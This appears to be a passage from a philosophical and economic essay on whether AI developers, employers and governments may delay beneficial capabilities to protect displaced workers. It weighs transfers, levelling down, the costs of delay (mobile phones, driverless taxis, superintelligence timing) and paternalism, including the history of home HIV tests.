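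Mill thought such cases were rare, because people introduced improvements gradually and paid for them out of new savings. If machinery ever spread fast enough to materially reduce the funds for employing labour, he wrote, legislators would have a duty to moderate "its rapidity". Even when total employment held up, they should look after the workers who lost their jobs, whom he described as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". His example assumes that wages come out of a fixed fund of capital, a theory that Mill gave up in 1869 and economists no longer accept. But his concern about speed does not depend on that theory, because displaced workers can move to other trades only if those trades are hiring.

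Researchers disagree about whether AI will cause losses on that scale. One camp, which Tawil says includes Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expects AI to replace a large share of office work within about a decade. They point out that earlier machines usually improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people obvious jobs to do, such as operating the machines, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once. Others expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, or expect it to create more work than it removes. Their view is supported by the fact that about 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Tawil also cites Stanford researchers who found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other groups, though other economists dispute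 how far AI has affected the labour market.

So Mill's argument is strongest for a capability that affects one trade in a growing economy. The bookkeeping system alone would probably not meet his condition for slowing down, but a general-purpose model might if it replaced bookkeepers, translators, clerks and junior lawyers in the same three years.

In *Trade Policy and Economic Welfare* (1974), the economist Max Corden described a "conservative social welfare function", under which governments avoid any significant fall in the real income of a significant section of the community, which could be a single trade. The function gives relatively low weight to increases in income and very high weight to decreases (Riassuntini's glossary entry *Conservative social welfare function*). Corden used the idea mainly to explain why governments hesitate to remove tariffs, but he also offered reasons in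 its favour. One was that it works as social insurance, because people who dislike risk are better off if they know the government will prevent sudden, large losses.

Corden's principle protects people from a fall in income, however well off they are. If AI halved surgeons' pay, they would suffer a large loss but still earn more than most of their patients. A government that followed the principle strictly would preserve the existing ranking of incomes and block many improvements that help poorer people. The principle is more plausible as a reason to soften or spread out a loss than to prevent it forever.

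### Developer, employer or state

Mill addressed legislators and Brown addresses public agencies, but the developer chooses when to release a product, and employers choose whom to dismiss. The developer and employers could each have prevented some of the loss, so causation alone doesn't settle who should bear it.

In the bookkeeping example, the developer charges $35,000 a year for a system that costs $30,000 to run, so it earns $5,000 for each bookkeeper replaced. An employer that was paying a bookkeeper $60,000 saves $25,000, and employers who compete with one another will pass much of that saving on to their customers. If the law made the developer pay each displaced bookkeeper $30,000 a year, the developer would have to charge at least $60,000 to cover its costs. No employer would then have a reason to switch, so full liability for the developer would amount to a ban. A government can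 tax everyone who gains, including customers, and so can pay for compensation without stopping the release.

Voluntary payments will probably also not be enough. If 100,000 bookkeepers each lost $30,000 a year, they would lose $3 billion a year in total. Anthropic's $350 million pledge would cover about six weeks of losses for this one occupation in one country, even if all of it went to compensation.

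Employers have more specific duties because they know the people affected. They can give notice, offer other work, or wait for people to retire. A manager who assures a bookkeeper in January that the job is safe and then buys the system in June has also created the kind of false expectation that E-International Relations describes.

The developer knows better than anyone when the product will be ready and what it will be able to do, so it should at least tell workers and governments this early and honestly. That gives them time to adapt, with little harm to customers. It is harder to say whether the developer should also wait if a government was warned in good time and did nothing. The developer did not cause the government's failure, but it can foresee who will suffer from it. Its reason to wait is stronger if the losses would be severe and a delay would postpone them, and weaker if a rival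 is about to release the same thing.

### Release, delay or transfers

The value of a delay depends on the alternatives. A hypothetical society has 10 workers who each earn $30,000 a year and 90 consumers who each earn $40,000. A new capability would take over the workers' jobs and lower prices for the consumers. The table gives average yearly real incomes over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars.

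| Policy | Each worker | Each consumer | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 30 | 40 | 3,900 |
| Release now | 20 | 42 | 3,980 |
| Delay | 26 | 41 | 3,950 |
| Release with transfers | 30.8 | 40.8 | 3,980 |

Under delay, the developer waits for five of the ten years. Consumers get their gain of 2 for only half the time, so their average is 41. Workers earn 30 for five years and then 22, for an average of 26. They earn 22 rather than 20 after the release because they have had time to retrain. Under release with transfers, the government collects 1.2 from each consumer and gives 10.8 to each worker.

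Total income is highest when the developer releases the capability now, with or without transfers. People who care only about the total would release it and would not mind whether anyone compensated the workers. People who give priority to the worst off would prefer delay to release without transfers, because the workers get 26 under delay instead of 20. But release with transfers is better than delay by both standards, because the total is 3,980 rather than 3,950 and the workers get 30.8 rather than 26.

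These transfers leave consumers with 40.8, slightly less than the 41 they would have under delay. With a smaller transfer of 0.9 from each consumer, consumers would keep 41.1 and each worker would have 28.1, so everyone would be better off than under delay.

Delay is an inefficient transfer. Compared with immediate release, it costs the consumers 90 in total and gives the workers 60, so a third of the money is lost. Taxes and benefits also waste something, because governments have to run them and people may work less in response. As long as they waste less than a third in this example, some transfer would leave everyone better off than delay would.

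Governments may still refuse to make transfers, and Tawil notes that American policymakers have often failed to compensate or retrain workers displaced by robots and trade. Without transfers, each worker gets 20 and each consumer 42 if the capability is released immediately, compared with 26 and 41 if it is delayed. Delay is better if an extra dollar for a worker matters more than one and a half times as much as an extra dollar for a consumer. Economists often assume that equal percentage changes in income matter equally. On that assumption, even a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing would choose delay, because the workers' 30 per cent gain outweighs the consumers' loss of just over 2 per cent, although there are nine times as many consumers.

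The answer changes if the workers are well paid. Suppose they are lawyers, who would earn 60 on average with immediate release and 80 with delay, while the consumers' figures stay the same. The consumers are now the worst off and do better with immediate release, so concern for the worst off favours releasing at once, though Corden's principle might still favour the lawyers. This matters for AI because many of the jobs at risk are in offices, and some of the people who would benefit from cheap legal or medical advice are poorer than the professionals who now sell it.

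A delay is also easier to defend if somebody uses it to arrange the transfers. The philosopher Aaron James argued in *Planning for Mass Unemployment* (2020) for introducing a basic income as a precaution, before anyone knows whether mass unemployment will come. Governments that did so could expand the payments quickly if they had to. A developer could then release a disruptive capability with less fear that workers would be left without support. A one-year delay that allowed such a system to start would do more good than a five-year delay with no specific purpose.

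Money may not replace everything that workers lose. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (2022), the political philosopher Tom Parr argued that society can embrace automation as long as it creates new job opportunities to compensate people whose livelihoods automation destroys. Jobs can give people company, standing and a sense of contributing, so a bookkeeper who receives 30.8 from the government may be worse off than one who earns 30. If so, the table overstates the case for cash transfers. Even then, delay may not be the best alternative, because the money that consumers would lose through delay could pay for training and new jobs instead. But retraining takes time, and Parr's condition would be hard to meet if a whole occupation disappeared in a year.

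### Levelling down

In the example, delay makes consumers poorer but workers richer. Some forms of withholding would make people worse off and help nobody. *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit, discusses the belief that inequality is bad in itself. People who hold this belief seem committed to saying that it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their sight, because they would then be equal to the blind, even though no blind person would benefit. Many people find that absurd, and this is known as the levelling-down objection. Parfit also described a view on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. This view gives no reason to take something from the rich unless somebody else gains.

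Israel came close to levelling down in the 1970s. Its public broadcaster transmitted in black and white, but many of the foreign programmes it bought were in colour, and some viewers owned colour sets. The government regarded these sets as a luxury that would widen social gaps, so it had the broadcaster remove the part of the signal that they needed to show colour. This made the picture worse for families with colour sets without improving it for anyone else. The policy did not even produce equality, because many of those with colour sets bought a device that restored the colour, though they had to keep adjusting it by hand. Israel completed the change to colour in the early 1980s.

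The government also wanted to save the foreign currency that people would spend on imported sets. If it used that currency for something poorer Israelis needed, they gained, and the policy was not pure levelling down. Some families may also have been glad to avoid the pressure to buy an expensive set. Equal television pictures did nothing for anyone by themselves, so whether the policy was defensible depends on how large these other benefits were.

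A developer that withholds a capability because releasing it would be unfair could make some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a company withholds an excellent AI tutor because only rich families could afford it for the first two years. Richer children would learn less, and poorer children might learn no more. But education is partly a competition. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift pointed out in 2006 that when a good's value depends on how much of it others have, taking some from those with the most can improve everyone else's position. If the tutored children would have taken university places from poorer children, withholding the tutor helps those poorer children. The company would have to compare that benefit with the learning that richer children lose, and with the chance that early sales would make the tutor cheap sooner.

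A delay that helps workers at first can also turn into levelling down. Once the last bookkeeper has retired, for example, continuing to withhold an automated bookkeeping system would cost its potential customers money without protecting anyone.

### Other countries and later generations

A country that delays a capability to protect its own workers may impose most of the cost on people elsewhere. Suppose we add to the example 100 people abroad with incomes of 5. Immediate release would raise their incomes to 6, perhaps because small traders could get their accounts done cheaply for the first time. Delay would raise them only to 5.5. These people are by far the worst off, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off, wherever they live, should now favour immediate release.

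Poorer countries can also lose from a release. Many people in the Philippines and India do office work for foreign companies, and they could lose it to AI with no claim on the taxes the developer pays at home. Hazra and colleagues argue that lower-income countries tend to consume AI rather than produce it, and that they have less power over its rules and fewer resources for adapting. Compensation paid only within the developer's country would therefore miss some of the people with the strongest claims. In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), James argued that trading countries share a duty to protect people from the harms of trade, through temporary barriers or compensation, so that nobody's life prospects are worse than they would have been in a closed economy. If the same duty applied to technology that crosses borders, rich countries would owe something to call-centre workers in Manila who lost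 their jobs to AI.

A similar problem arises between generations, as Mill's phrase about "posterity" suggests. Today's workers bear the losses from a new capability, while people not yet born may enjoy most of its benefits. Governments can borrow to compensate the workers and repay the debt out of later, higher incomes. A developer can't do that. By waiting, it can only move the loss to a later date, when different people will be doing the work.

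Delaying a capability to protect current workers may harm people who enter the occupation during the delay. Suppose a firm keeps a system that will replace bookkeepers secret for five years, while trainees take the places of the 2,500 bookkeepers who retire each year. By the end, 12,500 more young people will have trained for an occupation that is about to disappear. The delay benefits the bookkeepers who retire during it but harms their replacements. Announcing the system at the start would let most of these young people choose other work, though colleges would lose students and employers might struggle to fill vacancies before the system arrived.

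## What is owed to those who would benefit, and what does delay cost them?

While the bookkeeping firm waits, every business that would have bought its system keeps paying $60,000 for work it could have had for $35,000, and may never learn what it missed. How serious these businesses' complaint is depends on whether anyone has a claim to a product that its developer hasn't released, and on how much they lose by waiting.

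### Refusing help and blocking it

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He thought we should wade in, even though our clothes will get muddy, because we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Many philosophers who find his wider conclusions about charity too demanding still accept a duty to help when the need is grave and helping takes little sacrifice.

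The duty to rescue is much stronger for some products than for others. A car that rarely hits pedestrians comes close to rescuing people, while cheaper accounting doesn't rescue anybody. The usual excuse for not helping, that it would demand too much of the helper, is also weak for a developer with a finished product, because releasing it would bring in money. If the developer is withholding the product to protect workers, the burden of helping would fall on them instead. The developer is then like a rescuer who can reach a pond only by driving through a trader's market stall. The rescuer shouldn't drive through the stall to save a hat, but should do so to save a child, and somebody should pay the trader afterwards.

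Before a product exists, its future users have a much weaker claim. Nobody can demand that a particular engineer spend ten years on safer cars instead of teaching or writing music. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick extended this freedom to finished inventions. He imagined a medical researcher who makes a new treatment from materials available to anyone and will sell it only on certain terms. He argued that other people are no worse off than if the researcher had done nothing, and that they can still try to make the treatment themselves. Because his defence relies on others being free to make it, Nozick thought a patent should not bind someone who later invents the same thing independently.

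Withholding a finished product could count as harming people rather than failing to help them. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) argues that whether withdrawing aid kills someone or lets them die depends partly on who provided the aid and whether it still needs the provider's effort. In one example, someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter who has put a net below moves it to catch two other people. The firefighter lets the first person die, but if that person's enemy had pulled the firefighter's net away, the enemy would have killed them.

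By this test, a developer that keeps a finished product to itself resembles a firefighter who leaves the net in the truck. It needs a good reason for refusing to help, because helping would be so easy. A developer that uses patents, exclusive contracts or lobbying to stop others from offering the same product is closer to the enemy. Withdrawing a product after release falls between the two. A developer that closes an online service stops providing help it would have had to keep paying for, but one that remotely disables software customers have bought and run on their own computers takes away something they already had.

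Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, makes a similar distinction based on whether force is used. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating, the gunman harms the patient. Barnett thinks a government does the same when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine, whereas people who choose not to work on medicine only decline to contribute. On this view, a legal ban needs a stronger justification than a developer's own delay. But governments also use force to protect bystanders, and few people would object if the police stopped an operation that endangered the whole ward. A patient who dies waiting also loses just as much whether the delay was forced or voluntary.

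### Rights to science and rights to an invention

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) makes a similar right binding on the countries that ratify it. Both articles also protect inventors' and authors' interests in their own work, so both the people who want a product and the person who made it can appeal to them.

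The UN committee that monitors the Covenant interpreted the right in General Comment 25 (2020). It counted products of research, such as vaccines and fertilisers, among the benefits of science, and said states should make such benefits accessible without discrimination. These duties fall on states, which may fulfil many of them gradually as their resources allow, so a shopkeeper can't use the Covenant to make a company sell its bookkeeping system. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. The committee also warned that new technologies such as AI could increase unemployment and inequality, so its reading of the right leaves governments some room to slow the introduction of such technologies.

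American patent law gives inventors much more freedom to withhold. In *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1908), Eastern owned a patent on a machine for making self-opening paper bags but did not use it. When Continental used a similar machine, Eastern sued. The Supreme Court held that Eastern could leave its invention idle and still stop Continental from using it, because a patent is essentially a right to exclude others. By McMahan's test, Eastern was both refusing to help and preventing Continental from helping.

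This power has limits. The Court left open whether the public interest might sometimes justify refusing an injunction. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts have not automatically granted injunctions to patent owners who win their cases. A patent owner must also publish a description of the invention, and the patent normally expires twenty years after the application, while a trade secret has no such time limit.

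Many other countries can grant a compulsory licence when a patent owner doesn't use an invention. The licence lets someone else use it without the owner's consent in return for payment. The Paris Convention, a treaty on patents and trade marks, allows this, but applicants must usually wait at least three years after the patent is granted, and the owner can defeat the request by giving legitimate reasons for not using the invention. The treaty doesn't define those reasons, so an owner could at least argue that protecting jobs is one of them.

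Countries can also use compulsory licences to lower high prices. In 2012 India licensed the local firm Natco to make a cancer drug for which Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees a month. Natco had to sell it for less than 9,000 rupees a month and pay Bayer a royalty. Such a licence would do little for people who want an unreleased AI model. Developers protect their models mainly by keeping the weights secret, and a rival permitted to build the model under a patent licence would still lack them.

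### Pricing a delay: mobile telephones

People rarely notice the cost of a delay, because they have no bills or receipts for a product they couldn't buy. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated this cost for mobile telephones in the United States. The technology was ready for commercial use in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983. During those years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controlled the radio frequencies, could not decide whether to license AT&T, its rivals or both. Hausman put the resulting delay at seven to ten years.

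Hausman's method treats an unavailable product as if it were priced so high that nobody buys it. The lowest such price is the "virtual price". Once the product becomes available, each customer gains the difference between the most they would have paid and what they actually pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average customer gains half the difference between the virtual price and the actual price.

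Hausman estimated how demand responded to price using data from the thirty largest American urban markets between 1989 and 1993. A 1 per cent rise in price cut subscriptions by about 0.5 per cent. If demand followed a straight line, the average bill of $48.84 a month would have had to rise by about $96 before the last subscriber cancelled. Half of $96, multiplied by twelve months and 42 million subscribers, is about $24 billion a year, which is close to Hausman's lowest estimate. His main estimate was $49.8 billion, because he thought some users would have paid far more than a straight line implies.

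Mobile phones would have been worse and more expensive in 1983 than in 1994, so Hausman calculated the loss for 1983 under three assumptions.

| Assumption about 1983 | Consumers' loss in that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as great | $16.7 billion |

Hausman put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. The figures are rough. The $49.8 billion estimate has a standard error of $22.6 billion, and he had to project demand from the 1990s back to a time when few Americans had seen a mobile phone. He also counted a dollar's benefit to a rich early customer the same as a dollar's benefit to anyone else. The delay came from FCC arguments about licences, so the case doesn't show what a delay to protect workers would have achieved. But the method works whatever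 the reason for the delay, and even the lowest figure in the table is large.

People who decide on a delay may also greatly underestimate how much others will lose by it. Around the time of its break-up in the early 1980s, AT&T, which had invented the cellular system, predicted about 1 million mobile subscribers by 1999. There were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Hausman complained that the FCC did not seem to have considered consumers' losses at all in its decisions. A developer that delays a product should at least try to estimate what consumers will lose, and should remember that its forecast of demand may be far too low, as AT&T's was.

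### Driverless taxis

Delaying driverless taxis leads to injuries as well as financial losses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Fewer crashes in total |
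|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 |

Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet now covers about 200 million miles a year. At that pace it would avoid about 620 injury crashes a year, 40 of them serious. Its record is too short for us to conclude much about deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect only about three over the distance Waymo has driven.

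Waymo has an interest in these figures, but there are reasons to take them seriously. It must report even minor crashes to federal regulators, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, so it may understate the gap in serious injuries. Quartz (2026) noted that the research had passed peer review, but that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. In 2025 Understanding AI examined 45 of the company's most serious recent crashes. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure, in which a front wheel came off in Austin.

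The calculation also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven the same miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed home, and the cars drive empty between passengers. The number of crashes avoided is therefore probably below 620.

To compare this with drivers' earnings, suppose a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year and keeps $30,000 after fuel and other costs, or 75 cents a mile. Driving Waymo's 200 million miles in a year would take 5,000 such drivers, who would together earn $150 million. For every eight of those jobs, the cars avoid one injury crash a year, and for every 125, they avoid one serious crash a year.

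The US Department of Transportation's guidance values avoiding an average injury crash at roughly $300,000. With 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, the safety gain is worth about 93 cents a mile, somewhat more than the driver's 75 cents. The gain is about $1.81 a mile in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is high, but only 49 cents in Los Angeles, so a city considering a delay should start with its own crash rate.

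Drivers would not usually lose all their earnings, because many would find other work. If that work paid two-thirds as much, they would lose 25 cents a mile, which is less than the safety gain even in Los Angeles. On these assumptions, the safety lost through delay is worth more than the earnings it protects. There is still good reason to compensate the drivers, because their loss falls on a few thousand people, many with low incomes, while the safety gain is spread over everyone who uses the streets.

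Several American cities have considered making Waymo hold back its cars to protect drivers' jobs, which the company has not done itself. Pedestrians lose the same protection whether a company or a city causes the delay. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed an ordinance that its sponsors said was needed to protect drivers' jobs, according to Reason (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reported that it would ban driverless taxis until the city had studied their effect on drivers' employment, and would then require a human operator in every car. The Teamsters (2025), a union that includes lorry drivers, campaigned for the ordinance, citing both safety and livelihoods.

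In September 2026, Minneapolis considered a similar rule that would require a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, to sit within reach of a self-driving car's controls. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the rule's sponsor, Robin Wonsley, said it was about public safety and "protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation". Hughes thought jobs were the main motive, though Waymo's cars have also blocked emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. Waymo called the rule a de facto ban.

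If Waymo stayed in Minneapolis under this rule, the city would keep most of the safety benefit but lose the saving in labour, and if Waymo left, the city would lose both. The proposed job is also a strange one to protect, since the monitor would mostly watch a car drive itself. Unless the council set an end date, the rule would keep costing passengers money long after today's drivers had retired.

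Drivers in Massachusetts have already won a delay. The governor dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis after labour groups opposed it, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Many of those drivers probably work part-time. If they average 10,000 miles a year, together they drive 700 million miles and keep $525 million. If driverless taxis replaced all of those miles and matched Waymo's average crash rates, there would be about 2,170 fewer injury crashes a year, including 140 fewer serious ones. No company could replace all of those miles in one year, so a one-year delay would at first result in far fewer additional crashes than that.

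Other cities have considered rules that would still allow robotaxis. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reported that Portland councillors discussed capping fleet sizes and charging fees to retrain drivers. A $10,000 course for each full-time driver replaced, paid for over five years, would cost 5 cents a mile. The driver used to earn 75 cents a mile, so a fee of this size would probably not stop robotaxis from operating.

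*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, that would limit each robotaxi operator to 200 vehicles and give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. If each car drove 60,000 miles a year, 200 cars would do the work of 300 full-time drivers and avoid about 37 injury crashes. The council could then raise the limit as drivers found other work. This would be a staged release imposed by law, and the harm from delay would grow with the number of cars the limit kept off the road.

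Politicians hear more from taxi and ride-hailing drivers than from the people whom driverless cars would protect. WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city's lack of power over driverless cars* (2026) reports that about 100 people rallied outside City Hall in May 2026, many of them worried about those drivers' jobs. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 87 crashes that would have injured pedestrians, but the pedestrians who were spared don't know who they are, so they can't organize.

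### The cost of delaying AI as a whole

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much broader argument about the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human ability, given that it might kill everyone. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most diseases and even ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

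In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom's later models allow for caution about risk and for caring less about the distant future.

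In those models, people can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die in the meantime, about 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and halves every year. The first year of waiting removes 10 percentage points of risk, so it is well worthwhile. After about two and a half years, the risk is 3.4 per cent and falling by about 2.4 points a year, so it is time to launch. If safety research removed only a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be about eight months, because waiting would achieve little.

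This argument counts against delays that protect jobs only if they also delay the medical benefits. A company could withhold bookkeeping software and carry on with medical research. But protecting jobs may also delay the medical benefits indirectly. Bostrom points out that laws making it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI progress somewhat, since employers would have less reason to buy AI. If a law delayed cures for most causes of death by even one day, more than 100,000 additional people could die. Nobody knows whether such cures will come, or by how much a labour law would delay them.

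Bostrom adds that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable and secure people, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Giving priority to the worst off therefore favours speed in his model. But the same principle can favour delay if the worst off are low-paid workers who would lose their jobs.

Barnett puts even more weight on people alive today. He thinks we should usually choose what benefits them and those who will soon exist, and not let speculation about the next million years outweigh their interests. He concedes that his case for speed depends largely on the risk from AI being low. Others think the risk is far too high to justify speed. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in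 present circumstances. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and we count everyone who might live in the future.

A short delay can also be worthwhile for people alive today if it leads to a better transition. Suppose a capability would bring equal benefits every year for 40 years. Delaying it by a year loses a fortieth of the total. If the government uses that year to set up wage insurance, and this makes each of the remaining 39 years more than 2.6 per cent better, the total benefit is larger than it would have been without the delay. But someone who dies or is seriously injured during the extra year gets nothing from the better years that follow.

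Bostrom accepts part of this reply. His advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the AI quickly, then be ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system. A pause for social reasons could work similarly, since officials can plan better for a product they have seen. But Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium meant to allow for "social adjustments" could turn into a permanent ban. He worries less about a voluntary pause by a single leading developer, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up.

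## Is withholding a benefit for society's sake paternalistic?

Suppose the bookkeeping firm refuses to sell its system to small shops because it thinks their owners would lose track of their money. An owner who wanted the system could fairly reply that the decision is the owner's to make. If the firm refused in order to protect bookkeepers, the owner might still object, but not on the grounds that the refusal was paternalistic.

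Philosophers call the first kind of refusal paternalistic. In the standard analysis, given by Gerald Dworkin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, people act paternalistically when they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will make that person better off. A law requiring motorcycle helmets is paternalistic if its sole purpose is to protect the riders. A law against drunk driving is not, because it mainly protects other people on the road.

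Paternalism can be soft or hard. In an example from Mill, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a bystander who can't communicate the danger holds them back. A soft paternalist allows this only to find out whether the person knows about the damage and is choosing freely. If so, the bystander must let go. A hard paternalist thinks the bystander may sometimes keep holding on. Similarly, a soft paternalist might let the bookkeeping firm make shop owners read a page about the system's limits before they buy. Only a hard paternalist would let it turn away owners who had read and understood the page.

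### Does declining to offer something interfere with anyone?

Dworkin finds interference the trickiest part of the definition. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's best interests. The father acts for the child's good and without the child's consent. But the child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so Dworkin doubts that the father has interfered with the child's liberty. Similarly, a developer's would-be customers usually have no claim to a product that nobody has yet sold.

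Other philosophers define paternalism more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines it to include interfering with someone's decision-making by acting or failing to act. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that people can be paternalistic without limiting anyone's liberty, if they substitute their own judgment for another person's on a matter that is the other person's to decide. On that view, a shop assistant is paternalistic for refusing to sell a customer a saw in the belief that the customer would be happier hiring a carpenter, even if the shop next door sells saws.

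The broader view better explains why the shop owners would feel insulted. But the number of alternatives affects how much the refusal matters. If one of ten suppliers turns an owner away, the owner loses an afternoon finding another, but if the only supplier does, the owner can't act on their own judgment at all. So a developer well ahead of its rivals needs a better reason for a paternalistic refusal than a developer with many competitors does.

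### Whom is the delay meant to protect?

Withholding a capability is paternalistic only if the developer's aim is to protect users from their own choices. A developer might instead aim to protect other people, or to protect everyone from the combined effect of choices that are sensible for each person.

Dworkin's examples of cigarettes and pollution show the difference between protecting users and protecting other people. Stopping a company from making cigarettes is paternalistic toward smokers, because the government aims to protect them from a risk they knowingly accept. If the government stops a factory from polluting the air, it protects neighbours who never agreed to breathe the smoke. Bookkeepers are like the neighbours, because they don't decide whether shops buy the system. Delaying the release for their sake could still be paternalistic if they wanted it. Some self-employed bookkeepers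 might hope to use the system to serve five times as many clients, and the firm would overrule them if it insisted that they were better off without it.

Suppose a service finds every suitable vacancy in the country and sends each employer a truthful, well-written application. To illustrate the combined effect of sensible choices, the table shows one applicant's chance of finding a good job within three months.

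| | Other applicants don't use the service | Other applicants use it |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant doesn't use it | 50% | 20% |
| This applicant uses it | 70% | 40% |

Using the service adds 20 percentage points to an applicant's chance of getting a job, whatever the other applicants do, so everyone has a good reason to subscribe. But once everyone has subscribed, employers receive thousands of applications for each vacancy and take much longer to fill it. Each applicant's chance is then 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the service had never existed. An applicant could sensibly subscribe and still vote to take the service off the market.

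Mill described a similar problem in *The Principles of Political Economy*. He supposed that factory workers would be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten for nearly the same pay. If most of them stopped at nine, each could still gain by working the tenth hour, so the shorter day would not last. Mill thought a law might be necessary in such cases "to give effect to" people's judgment of their own interests, not to overrule it. Dworkin agreed in his 1972 essay *Paternalism* that such a law is not paternalistic, because it gives people something they already see as a benefit and can't get by acting alone.

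People sometimes want a product to disappear even while they use it. In a 2023 experiment, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students would need about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would pay about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. The video game hobbyists who rebuilt old programs may have faced something similar, since each could finish a project sooner with AI, but the hobby lost much of its appeal.

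A developer can't assume that its customers feel this way. If job applicants saw the table and still wanted the service, withholding it for their own good would be paternalistic after all. Someone whose disability makes forms exhausting might have a 10 per cent chance without the service and a 40 per cent chance with it, even when everyone else uses it. Withholding it would protect other applicants but leave that person worse off. The developer could instead limit each customer to ten applications a week, which would prevent the flood and still spare disabled applicants most of the work.

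### Home HIV tests

In the next three cases, governments rather than developers withheld the products. The governments almost certainly interfered with people, so the main question is whether their reasons were paternalistic.

In late 1987 a company run by Elliott Millenson asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a rapid home blood test for HIV. According to Fortune's *The quiet scandal of the HIV home test kit* (2012), the FDA declined to accept the application for review. It then took 24 years to approve a test that people could complete at home.

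| Date | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| March 1988 | Refused to consider a rapid home test |
| July 1990 | Agreed to review kits for collecting blood at home, but kept its earlier criteria |
| February 1995 | Announced that it might approve home collection kits |
| May 1996 | Approved the first one, Confide |
| 2005 | Began to consider rapid home tests |
| July 2012 | Approved the first one, OraQuick |

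One fear about home HIV tests was that people who learned alone that they were infected would panic or kill themselves. *The evolution of HIV self-testing and the introduction of digital interventions* (Fischer, Abrahams and colleagues, 2023) describes a man in San Francisco who killed himself in 1985 after learning that he was infected. Activists handed out copies of his obituary at the first public hearing on home tests. Fear for users' own safety was a paternalistic reason to withhold the tests from people who wanted them. Officials also worried that someone with a false negative result might infect a partner, which was a reason to withhold the tests to protect other people.

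Confide addressed the first fear while still letting people test themselves. Users pricked a finger, posted the blood to a laboratory and telephoned for the result a week later. A trained counsellor spoke to anyone whose result was positive. When it announced the approval, FDA (1996) cited more accurate tests, new treatments for infected people who had no symptoms yet, and the public health benefits of more people knowing their status. BioCentury's *Mother, please* (1996) joked that the agency had "just declared the American public mature enough" for home testing.

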